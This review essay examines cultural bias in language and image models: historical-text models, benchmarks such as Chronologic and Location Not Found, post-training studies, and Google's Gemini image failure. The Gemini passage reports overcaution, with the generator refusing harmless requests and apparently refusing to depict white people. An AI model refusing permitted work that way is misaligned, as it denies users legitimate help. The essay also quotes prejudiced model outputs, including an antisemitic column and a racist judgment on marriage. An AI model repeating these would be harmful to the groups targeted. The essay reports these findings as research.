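Old print has to be converted into text by optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads pictures of pages. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on OCR text and on human transcriptions of the same works. With ordinary OCR, a model learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the human transcriptions. Cleaning up obvious errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%. Newer image-reading models make fewer mistakes, but the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts, which would be another source of leakage.

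Scrambled pages are often a bigger problem than misread letters. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages from the Polish collection by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected because the software had, for example, mixed two columns line by line or dropped the end of a sentence.

Scan quality can also affect whose writing a model learns from. Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard books with high OCR scores. This probably favours cleanly printed books over cheaply printed ones, much as web filters favour pages that look like good writing.

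### How chat training brings the present back

The usual material for teaching a model to answer questions is modern. Levine and colleagues at first avoided it by making questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides.

Levine and colleagues then had talkie respond to varied, newly generated requests and trained it toward the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version answered in listicles after the training.

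Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every word of a training answer had to appear in a passage from before 1913 or on a short list of function words, such as "the" and "thou". Software discarded answers that broke this rule. Modern models still had some influence, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for a first set of 1,000 answers and a language model judged which examples were good enough to keep.

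This restriction may make the model less helpful. A language model compared TypewriterLM's answers with those of GPT-1900, which was tuned on freely written modern answers. TypewriterLM won at most 46.5% of the comparisons, although it has more than twice as many parameters. Neither team reports how much chat training changed its model's moral or political views, so the size of this modern influence is unknown.

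### Two ways of scoring, two rankings

*Chronologic*, published in September 2026, tests whether a model can answer as a particular kind of writer would have done between 1831 and 1930. Each of its 866 questions, drawn from 187 texts, specifies a context. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The model must give the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way, founding the Hindu College long before Macaulay intervened. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

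There are two ways to score a model. Likelihood scoring checks whether the model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the three to seven wrong answers. In free writing, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with authentic and flawed ones. The table shows scores for filling gaps in a text, writing a passage on request, and knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Likelihood: gaps | Likelihood: passages | Likelihood: knowledge | Writing: gaps | Writing: passages | Writing: knowledge |
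| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

(The likelihood scores are for talkie before chat training, and the writing scores are for its chat version.)

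The comparison between talkie and its twin is the best evidence so far that replacing the training text changes the probabilities a model assigns to statements about the world. On gaps and passages, talkie scored about twice as high as its twin. Its absolute scores are less impressive, since guessing would give between 12.5% and 25% on a question with one authentic answer.

Part of talkie's advantage is style, since a model trained on modern text may prefer a wrong answer just because it sounds modern. When the researchers fine-tuned a small version of Qwen on period text, its score on gaps rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost as high as talkie's. Its score on passages rose only from 9.5% to 14.9%, and its knowledge score fell slightly.

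Commercial models lead by a wide margin in free writing. They were not given the likelihood test because it requires probabilities that closed models do not readily provide. Qwen 2.5 72B, which was given both tests, scored below talkie on every measure in the likelihood test but above it on gaps and knowledge in free writing, so the form of the test alone can reverse those two rankings. Talkie still wrote better passages than both Qwen and GPT-4o.

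Free writing also requires skills that have little to do with the past. A model has to follow complicated instructions, which talkie does poorly. Recent commercial models can work through a problem at length before answering, and then need to produce only one suitable answer. To do well on likelihood, a model must give sensible probabilities to several answers it did not write. A museum chatbot only has to write suitable answers, but a historian who wants to know how acceptable a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would have been in other decades needs a model that gives sensible probabilities. *Chronologic* concludes that no model is yet good enough for that.

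Even the best models still produce pastiche. The top score on passages was 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. Commercial models tend to exaggerate whatever differs most from the present, using "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and making women too pious. However, they match a requested date well. GPT-6 Astra's prose sounded about four years too late on average, compared with about 13 years for talkie, which was trained on text from the whole century but did not learn to keep the decades apart.

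A test written in modern English can also understate what a model trained on old texts has learned. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of TypewriterLM, which was trained on old texts, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Qwen3-4B's lead shrank from 30 points to 14.

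### Views on race, sex and empire

None of these tests directly measures the prejudices people associate with the past, and most of the evidence on those is anecdotal. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875. They plotted 50 words so that words the model represents similarly appear close together. "Progress" appeared near "empire", "dominion" and "conquest". In BERT, an older model trained on modern text, it appeared near "improvement" and "machine". The result is plausible, but the researchers chose the words, and the two models differ in design as well as data.

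Some of their interpretations are harder to accept. When they prompted the model with "computer", it produced text about an enlarged lung full of pus. They attribute this to a chain of Victorian associations from calculation to medical statistics to disease. A simpler explanation is that the model was weak and produced irrelevant text. In Luo and colleagues' test, it recalled no events correctly under the stricter rule.

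Kocur tried to count how often the largest Polish model produced prejudiced text. The model continued 2,577 neutral openings, and 320 of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which is too few to estimate a rate. Kocur also used five modern language models to classify an earlier batch, but the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the Polish model produced an antisemitic newspaper column with invented population figures. Kocur did not run these prompts on a modern Polish model, so the results don't show how much training on old text affected the answers.

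*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences on topics such as contraception, married women's paid work, same-sex relations and interracial marriage. They had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each sentence many times with a judgment and a reason, then chose one typical answer from each model. The two models' answers were opposed on ten of the 12 sentences. Talkie's answer called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony".

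This is good evidence that the two models express different values, but the cause is less certain. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size and chat training as well as in training text, and the researchers had to force it to take sides because it often declined to. They note that talkie's modern twin would be a better comparison. They also picked some questions because public opinion on them had changed greatly, so the models would probably agree more often on a broader set.

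It is also unclear whether talkie's answers match the views of people in 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and for five of them talkie's answer matched the majority's in the oldest available poll. Random guessing would do at least that well about 36% of the time. The polls were also taken after talkie's cutoff, between 1936 and 1969.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that developers should leave such prejudices in the models, because removing them would falsify the record and make the models useless for studying racism and empire. Kocur agrees that suppressing the prejudices would make the models less valuable to historians, but recommends against offering the models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation. Neither argument shows that a model's prejudices are those of the population, since they may be those of the people who got into print.

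### Whose past the models learn

The collection behind *TimeCapsule* contains five masculine pronouns for every feminine one. More than a third of its documents are parliamentary or legal, and men dominated both Parliament and the law. India appears more often than Ireland or Scotland, but mostly as a place for the British to govern, trade with or convert. A model trained on these documents learns about Indians almost entirely from text written by other people.

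The old texts available for training depend on what libraries keep and what institutions scan. TypewriterLM relies heavily on Harvard's library, so its text is mostly American, with some British additions and no historical records from other English-speaking regions. Talkie's makers kept mainly to English because they are native speakers and wanted to check the sources themselves. They plan to add other languages.

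Almost four fifths of the text in the Polish collection comes from a single source, the digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Poland had no state of its own for most of the period, and 62% of the scanned documents come from Austria-Hungary, which ruled Kraków, 23% from the Russian Empire and 6% from the German Empire. The Polish National Library has the best collection of the period's press, but its text is missing because Kocur could not download it in the summer of 2026.

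This mix affects what the model writes. Printers of the period spelled the Polish word for "commission" either *komisya* or *komisja*. The newer *-cja* type of spelling accounts for 52% in print from the Russian Empire but 7% in print from the German Empire. The largest model used it 27% of the time, close to the 33% in a sample of the collection that Kocur kept out of training. With more newspapers from Warsaw, the model would probably have used it more often. The opinions the model expresses could shift in the same way where opinions varied between the three empires, though nobody has measured this.

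Old texts used for training also contain later changes. Twentieth-century editors added modern punctuation to all of Liu's classical Chinese texts, and much of the text was automatically converted from simplified to traditional characters. The 1840 cutoff therefore applies at most to the wording.

To broaden its sources, *Chronologic* includes works by women, a formerly enslaved man's life story, and English-language books published in Dublin and four Asian cities, including Bombay and Tokyo. It still describes the result as mostly elite experience. A model said to represent people picked at random from the streets in 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build.

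### Can a model answer for the dead?

In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed using models trained on historical text as simulated participants in studies of past societies. The idea is attractive because Gallup began polling only in 1935, and researchers can't ask new questions of people who left only diaries. They can interview people who lived through a period, but what those people learned later affects their memories. Later knowledge also affects a modern model's answers, and telling it to ignore everything after 1930 doesn't reliably prevent this.

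One objection to these models is that they may reflect what people wrote rather than what they thought. People wrote for editors, courts and congregations, and often kept their own opinions to themselves. A model also blends the views of writers who disagreed, and no actual person in 1913 held the mixture of views found in TypewriterLM. Most of that model's text comes from the nineteenth century, so its answers may reflect the 1850s more than 1913, the date on its label.

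The proposal is also hard to check. Researchers needed surveys of living people to discover how poorly modern models imitate a country's opinions. No such surveys exist for 1890, so the same error would go unnoticed. Expert readers may not catch it either. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two literary scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten written by their model, and the scholars mistook 45% of the genuine passages for machine writing.

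Yakura and colleagues conclude that a historical model should be treated as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, not as a person sampled from a past population. On that view, a historian could use talkie to find arguments worth looking for in the archive, but would still need evidence from the archive that anyone made them.

Their experiment shows why the distinction matters outside universities. In it, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgments. Beforehand, both groups thought that people 100 years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. After a session with talkie, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and participants no longer perceived a moral decline. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

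Some of this effect may have come from telling participants that the model was historical, and the researchers measured it only minutes later. But participants revised their opinion of a whole generation after talking to a model whose answers to moral questions matched the old polls on five of eight questions.

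## Cultural content after pretraining and attempts to restore it

Talkie learned from old books, but its developers then trained it toward answers that a modern chatbot preferred, and its manner became more modern. Ordinary models also go through post-training, and if the examples rarely cover Nigerian weddings or Korean office etiquette, a model could lose some of the cultural variety it learned from the web, even if its developer had carefully balanced the web text.

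### Cultural content in 5.6 million samples

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that cultural content shrinks as training proceeds. The researchers, from Cohere's research lab, used one of the company's language models to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets. They counted a sample as cultural if it concerned facts about a culture, social norms, values that differ between groups, or stereotypes, or if it mentioned things like local dishes and holidays. The model also tagged each sample's subject, its task and the place it was about.

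| Dataset | Use | Samples tagged | Cultural share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Learning to follow instructions | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning which answers to prefer | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Learning to reason | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% |
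| PRISM | Preferences collected from a multilingual community | 8,000 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline across the first four datasets, but the share rises from 12% in the instruction data to 18% in the preference data. Mathematics explains most of this rise, since it makes up 42% of Dolci's prompts and only 4% of UltraFeedback's. The four datasets also come from separate projects rather than successive stages of one model's training, so the figures cannot show how much any particular model lost.

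Differences in tagging probably exaggerate the first drop. The tagger read the whole text of each CulturaX web page, which could be up to 5,000 tokens long, but only the user's side in the other datasets. Sahu and colleagues reasonably assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but a neutral prompt can get one too. For example, a request for a wedding menu mentions no culture, but almost any answer will reflect a particular one.

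As a rough estimate from the published figures, about 35% of Dolci's prompts would be cultural if they were cultural as often as CulturaX's pages on the same subjects. Dolci's larger share of mathematics, science and code therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall from 65% to 12%. The rest of the fall occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for instance, 88% of the web pages are cultural, compared with 49% of the Dolci prompts, though some of that gap may exist only because prompts are shorter.

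What counts as cultural is also debatable. The definition includes translation, so the tagger marked 95% of translation tasks as cultural. One published example is a request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. When three people tagged the same samples with seven culture labels, their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the majority of them ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. People agreed much more on which place a sample concerned, scoring at least 0.71 in every language except Korean.

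Even with these problems corrected, OpenThoughts, which is 89% mathematics, could not plausibly be rich in cultural content. But a reasoning dataset doesn't need to resemble the web, and a fairer comparison is with what people ask chatbots about. In ShareLM, tagged the same way as the instruction data, 24% of the samples are cultural, about twice the share in Dolci. The Aya Dataset and PRISM, although small, show that developers can collect post-training data with far more cultural content by asking people in many countries to write it. The earlier audit of American and British English found a similar imbalance in post-training data, with American forms outnumbering British ones in every dataset.

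### Why so many answers mention Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests which cultures models pick when a question leaves the place open. One question, for example, asks which sacred texts people study in a region of the model's choosing. The test has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, each in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. The researchers put them to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and had another model list the countries in each answer. When they checked 264 answers by hand, the lists were right about 98% of the time.

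Two thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. This was most common in languages with little text online. The models chose such a country in 83% of answers in Assamese and 31% in English. When those countries are excluded, five of the eight models referred to Japan most often and two to the United States, with one tie. In English, the models mentioned Japan in 27% of answers and the United States in 19%.

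The title overstates the result. In the 23 languages other than Japanese, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States in 12 and less often in 11, including Hindi, Korean, Swahili and Hausa. Japan's overall lead comes mainly from large languages such as English, Chinese and Russian.

A preference for Japanese examples also differs from a preference for Japanese values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with survey results from six countries. Most models came closest to the United States by default and had trouble matching Japan even when told to. Perhaps models use Japan as a convenient example because its customs are distinctive and widely written about in many languages, but neither study tests this explanation.

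To find out when the preference appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models, which have had only pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions. They did this in English only. The table gives averages per model.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable answers, out of 1,320 | 1,077 | 1,307 |
| Answers mentioning Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Answers mentioning the United States | 299 | 343 |
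| Answers mentioning India | 146 | 92 |
| Answers mentioning China | 70 | 97 |
| Number of different places mentioned | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness (1 if every place came up equally often) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

After instruction tuning, models named more places but concentrated more heavily on a few of them. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning sharply increases references to Japan and the United States. The evidence for Japan is good, since mentions rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. As a share of usable answers, U.S. mentions fell from 28% to 26%, because the base models failed to give a usable answer much more often than the tuned ones.

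The researchers also say that tuning makes models from different countries more alike. Yet average mentions of China across the three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model, rose from 45 to 214 after tuning. A developer's home country can evidently influence a model at this stage.

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers showed them sample answers that named two preselected countries and discarded any reply that repeated those countries. The tuned models got an ordinary chat prompt. Because this difference could distort the comparison, the researchers also gave three tuned OLMo models the base models' prompt, and Japan and the United States remained prominent.

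OLMo is useful for this question because its developers also publish the version from right after supervised fine-tuning, the step that trains the model on example answers.

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after fine-tuning | Japan: final | US: base | US: after fine-tuning | US: final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
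| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The largest shift came with supervised fine-tuning in all four cases. The smaller OLMo 2 moved mainly toward the United States, while both versions of OLMo 3 moved mainly toward Japan. The base version of OLMo 3 gave no usable answer to 608 questions, which makes its counts look low. But even as a share of usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from 5% in the base version to 32% in the ordinary version.

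Dolci, the instruction dataset that Sahu and colleagues tagged, was made for OLMo 3, so the two studies can be compared. Dolci's cultural prompts mention India more often than any other place, but after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B mentioned India in 97 answers and Japan in 395. The number of prompts about a country is therefore a poor predictor of how often the model will mention it. The model may mention Japan more because of the example answers, which Sahu and colleagues did not tag, or because fine-tuning brought out something it had already learned from the web.

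### An American answer added to the local one

Questions of fact make it possible to say when a default is wrong. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, used 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied the right answers for 49 places. The questions name no country, so the language is the only clue. The researchers measured the pull toward American answers in the 11 languages other than English:

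US bias = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected from coincidence

The second term is needed because the local and American answers are sometimes the same. The dataset gives the drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a reply of 21 to an Indonesian question does not indicate bias. Across 32 models, 50% of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence, which gives a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

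Most of these replies were less harmful than the average suggests. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. For example, when asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, a model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model gave an American answer that is also valid in some countries that share the language, such as 911 for a question in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer completely, as when a model was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date for the American one.

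Instruction tuning increased the US bias in every model family that the researchers compared. They attribute this to the tuned models' tendency to offer several answers. Tuned models named more countries, and the United States was nearly always among them. The more a model's lists grew after tuning, the more its US bias rose (a correlation of 0.95). The same tendency improved coverage of countries that share a language. Base models tended to name one country, usually a populous or Western one, while tuned models spread their answers more evenly, so places like Haiti or Bolivia were less likely to be left out in favor of France or Spain.

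### Training again on the cultural examples

One remedy for post-training data with too little cultural content is to train the model on more of it. Sahu and colleagues tried this on Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They took 50,000 English prompts from Dolci and translated them into the model's 66 other languages, which produced 3.1 million examples. They then kept the 15% that their tagger had marked as cultural and trained the model further on those.

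In a second experiment, they kept all 3.1 million examples and used the tags as labels. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya twice, once on the plain examples and once with tags added to the end of prompts and the start of answers. They removed the tags from half the prompts and dropped others at random so that the model wouldn't rely on tags that users would never type.

| Test (scores in %) | Finished model | Finished model, trained further on cultural examples | Base model, trained on all examples | Base model, trained on all examples with tags |
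| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Academic knowledge (Global MMLU) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

Further training on the cultural examples barely changed the cultural scores and lowered the model's mathematics score by five points. Sahu and colleagues call the cultural results disappointing and note that earlier studies had more success with data written specifically to teach culture. Their examples were a weak test of the idea because they kept the subjects of the English originals, as translated exams do. They also did not train a copy of the model on an equally large random selection, so the loss in mathematics may have come from the extra training rather than the focus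 on culture.

The tags did much better, adding eight points on social norms and six on stereotypes with no loss in mathematics. The comparison was controlled, since both models had seen the same examples, but it covers only one small model and one dataset. The tagged model overtook the finished model on social norms, even though the finished model had a bigger and better mixture of training data, but it was still almost 20 points behind on stereotypes.

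It is less clear that the cultural tags caused the improvement. The researchers added every tag they had, including those for subject, task, language and place. A model that learns to identify the country in a question before answering it might do better on social norms even without any label for culture. Training a third model with all the tags except the cultural ones would have settled this.

The result also fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. Tagging added no new cultural material but seems to have helped the model use what its data already contained. The score that did not improve was for everyday cultural knowledge, where missing material should matter most.

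### Correcting the five worst-served groups

A developer could instead find the people a model represents worst and train it on their answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did this with three open models: Gemma 3 12B from the United States, Bielik 11B from Poland and Qwen3 4B from China. They asked each model to answer World Values Survey questions as each of 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age group and education.

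They scored the models by how far the spread of answers would have to move to match that of real respondents:

mismatch = average distance the answers must move ÷ greatest possible distance

Suppose a question has four ordered options. Half of the group chose the first and half the second, while the model always chooses the third. To match the group, half of the model's answers must move two steps and half must move one. That averages 1.5 steps out of a possible three, so the mismatch is 0.5. Unlike a simple count of wrong answers, this measure treats "agree" as closer than "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

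The researchers then picked the five groups with the worst scores and fine-tuned on fewer than 1,200 examples, which took under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. They used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by freezing the original model and training a small set of added parameters. For Bielik, the mismatch fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved.

Before corrective fine-tuning, Bielik's five worst-served groups were elderly Americans. Afterwards, they were elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning redistributes bias instead of removing it. The change in the list doesn't prove this on its own, because when the five worst groups improve, others become the worst-served even if the model treats them exactly as before. But it does show why a developer who checks only the corrected groups could declare success too early. The scores also depend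 on the model's survey answers, which can shift with the wording of the prompt.

### The same data in different models

Developers could avoid such trial and error if they knew in advance which data would help. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, looked for measurable signs of good cultural training data in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They collected nine to 13 datasets per language, from exam questions to news and social media posts. They measured how varied each dataset's vocabulary was, how much its examples repeated one another, how similar the examples were in meaning and how clearly they fell into groups. They then combined these measures into three scores, using the same statistical technique that produces the axes of the cultural map.

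They then fine-tuned separate copies of three models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, on each dataset with the same settings, and tested the copies on cultural knowledge, values and norms. No score predicted success in every case. The first score is high for collections of targeted questions or definitions and low for news and how-to articles. Higher values correlated with better results for Llama in Arabic on one test of cultural knowledge (0.85), but with worse results for Mistral in Japanese on another (−0.68).

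These correlations don't prove that data which helps one model harms another, since they come from different languages and different tests. In Japanese alone, three models, three scores and seven tests yield 63 correlations, each based on ten datasets, so a few would look strong by chance.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Masoud and colleagues took examples with high or low values from the same dataset and compared them with a random selection of equal size. In Japanese, examples that scored high on the first measure helped most, especially for Llama. In Arabic, the third measure gave the clearest signal, and the Chinese results were too weak to support a conclusion. These results are a reason not to choose a "cultural" dataset just because it improved someone else's model. Masoud and colleagues recommend checking any selection rule against random examples for each language and model.

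### Models built closer to home

Governments and companies outside the United States often build their own models in the hope that these will fit local users better. But none of the three models that Czolgowski and Iyasele tested matched the values of its home country best. The largest mismatch for any pairing of model and country, 0.436, was between Qwen and Chinese respondents. Qwen's size may explain its poor score, since it had about a third of the parameters of the other two, but it does not explain why Gemma and Bielik also failed to favour their own countries.

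DeepSeek's models are among the largest with published weights, so size is not an issue for them. Luther and Brown tested two and found that they, like the other models, had trouble matching Chinese values. Sahu and colleagues also cite *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), in which Agarwal, Shukla and others conclude that even regional models lack cultural alignment. The earlier results for Jais, the Arabic-focused model, are similar, though Jais is also small.

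Local developers can still change the content of a model's output. Instruction tuning made Qwen much more likely to use China as an example, and developers in China clearly control their models' output on Chinese politics. Matching the values of ordinary people may be harder because the data used after pretraining is often not local. A regional team that relies on translated English prompts, as Sahu and colleagues did, would have this problem.

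### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

These experiments reflect a disagreement about why a model answers badly about a culture. Sahu and colleagues criticize most remedies, including prompts that name a country, for assuming that the model already has the knowledge and only has to be prompted to use it. They think the training data often never contained enough of it. The distinction matters to a developer with a limited budget, because adding missing knowledge requires new text, whereas a better prompt or a tag might be enough to bring out knowledge the model already has.

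*Location Not Found* provides some of the best evidence that models have local knowledge they don't use by default. When the researchers added a line such as "Locale: Mexico" to each question, the stronger models answered more than 70% correctly. These models had evidently learned many of the local facts but had trouble choosing which to give when no country was named. Among the stronger models, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining mistakes. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that scale will not stop models from defaulting to American answers, but that share can grow even while the number of such mistakes falls.

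Differences between languages also suggest that models have learned cultural facts they don't always produce. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested models in several languages on more than 750 questions about 29 regions, and accuracy on the same region varied significantly with the language. A model that gets a fact right in one language and wrong in another has learned the fact. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) makes a similar case for myths from ten cultures, using 18 open models. It also tests whether models do better in English because they split other languages into more pieces. Across 120 combinations of model and language, the number of pieces had no relation to the size of the English advantage. However, Tiny Aya Global, the model that Sahu and colleagues tried to improve, did better in the local language than in English for six of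 the ten cultures.

Prompts that name a country work for a similar reason, and they moved seven of Luther and Brown's eight models closer to the intended culture. However, a model can also shift toward a country by exaggerating a stereotype, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

Other results suggest that some knowledge really is absent. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) built questions from Wikipedia articles in various languages and found that models did better when the knowledge also existed in English. The paper acknowledges that subjects with no English article may simply be more obscure. Scoring can also make knowledge look missing when the model has it. Exact-match scoring marked GPT-5 wrong on 79 of 108 questions based on Japanese articles, but many of those errors came from how a Japanese name had been translated or spelled in Roman letters.

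The evidence that models lack cultural knowledge, and so cannot be prompted to show it, is strongest for the places with the least text. In the DiSCo test, models did worst on Northern Nigeria even when the prompt said that the user lived there. Only one of the 50 places mentioned most often in CulturaX's cultural pages is in Africa. This is partly because Sahu and colleagues sampled the same number of pages from every language except English, and that favours countries that have a language to themselves.

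Both sides are probably right about different places. For Mexico or Japan, a large model has plenty of cultural knowledge and mostly needs information about the user. For Northern Nigeria it may have very little, and better prompts will soon stop helping. The tagging experiment is consistent with this, since tags improved results on the test of social norms but not on everyday knowledge.

Sahu and colleagues say they cannot tell how much cultural knowledge from pretraining is lost or overwritten later, or how much cultural data a model needs. Researchers could test for this loss directly by asking OLMo's published base model and each later version the same questions, with the country named. If the later versions still answered correctly, the funnel would have changed only what the model mentions first.

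## Image generators that rewrite the user's request

Developers also try to correct image generators that show too narrow a range of people. The best-known attempt, in Google's Gemini chatbot, failed publicly. Google added an image generator to Gemini early in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks the generator had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to depict white people. Google suspended all images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

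Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted the pictures to show a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

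Raghavan does not describe the tuning. Google could have used training examples, hidden instructions, or software that added ethnicities to the user's request. The last is plausible because OpenAI's DALL-E 3 is known to have used such software, but for Gemini it remains an inference. Raghavan also promised extensive testing before Google restored the feature, but did not say what the company had tested before launch.

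### The narrow defaults behind the tuning

Google was trying to fix a real problem. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) measured which continent a generator depicts when the prompt doesn't specify one. The researchers generated pictures of household objects for North America, Asia and Africa, used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each continent. They generated the same objects with no continent in the prompt and checked which average each picture was closest to. North America was closest for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors and armchairs, and 96% of kitchens.

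These figures probably overstate how American the pictures were, because the comparison had no average for Europe. A French front door might also have been closer to the North American average than to the Asian or African ones. But the pictures clearly did not represent the world's homes, and a company with users in Lagos and Jakarta had good reason to want more variety.

### From two words to a paragraph

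A request such as "a family" leaves almost every detail of the picture open, including the number of people, their ages and their clothes. Many commercial services fill in these details with a hidden step called prompt revision. A language model expands, translates or otherwise changes the user's text, and the image model then draws a picture from the new text. Users typically can't turn this step off, and the ordinary web version doesn't show them the new text. Programmers who connect to the service directly can sometimes read it.

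*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of these rewrites. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as a family of five having a picnic, with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Google's Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man in a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress embracing on a beach at sunset.

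Researchers can see the revised prompt only if the company provides it. Urman and colleagues had planned to include an xAI system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt.

### What three systems add to 31 settings

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW to measure what this step adds. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as housing, work, policing and holidays. They then made 31 local versions of each prompt by adding a place and translating the result into a local language, so that "a living room" became "a living room in Italy", in Italian. The versions cover 15 languages, and some places appear in more than one. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. With the English originals, there are 8,960 prompts. The researchers submitted them to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen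 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected the revised text.

Their first score measures how far naming a place changes the revised prompt:

markedness = 1 − similarity in meaning between the revised prompt with the place and the revised prompt without it

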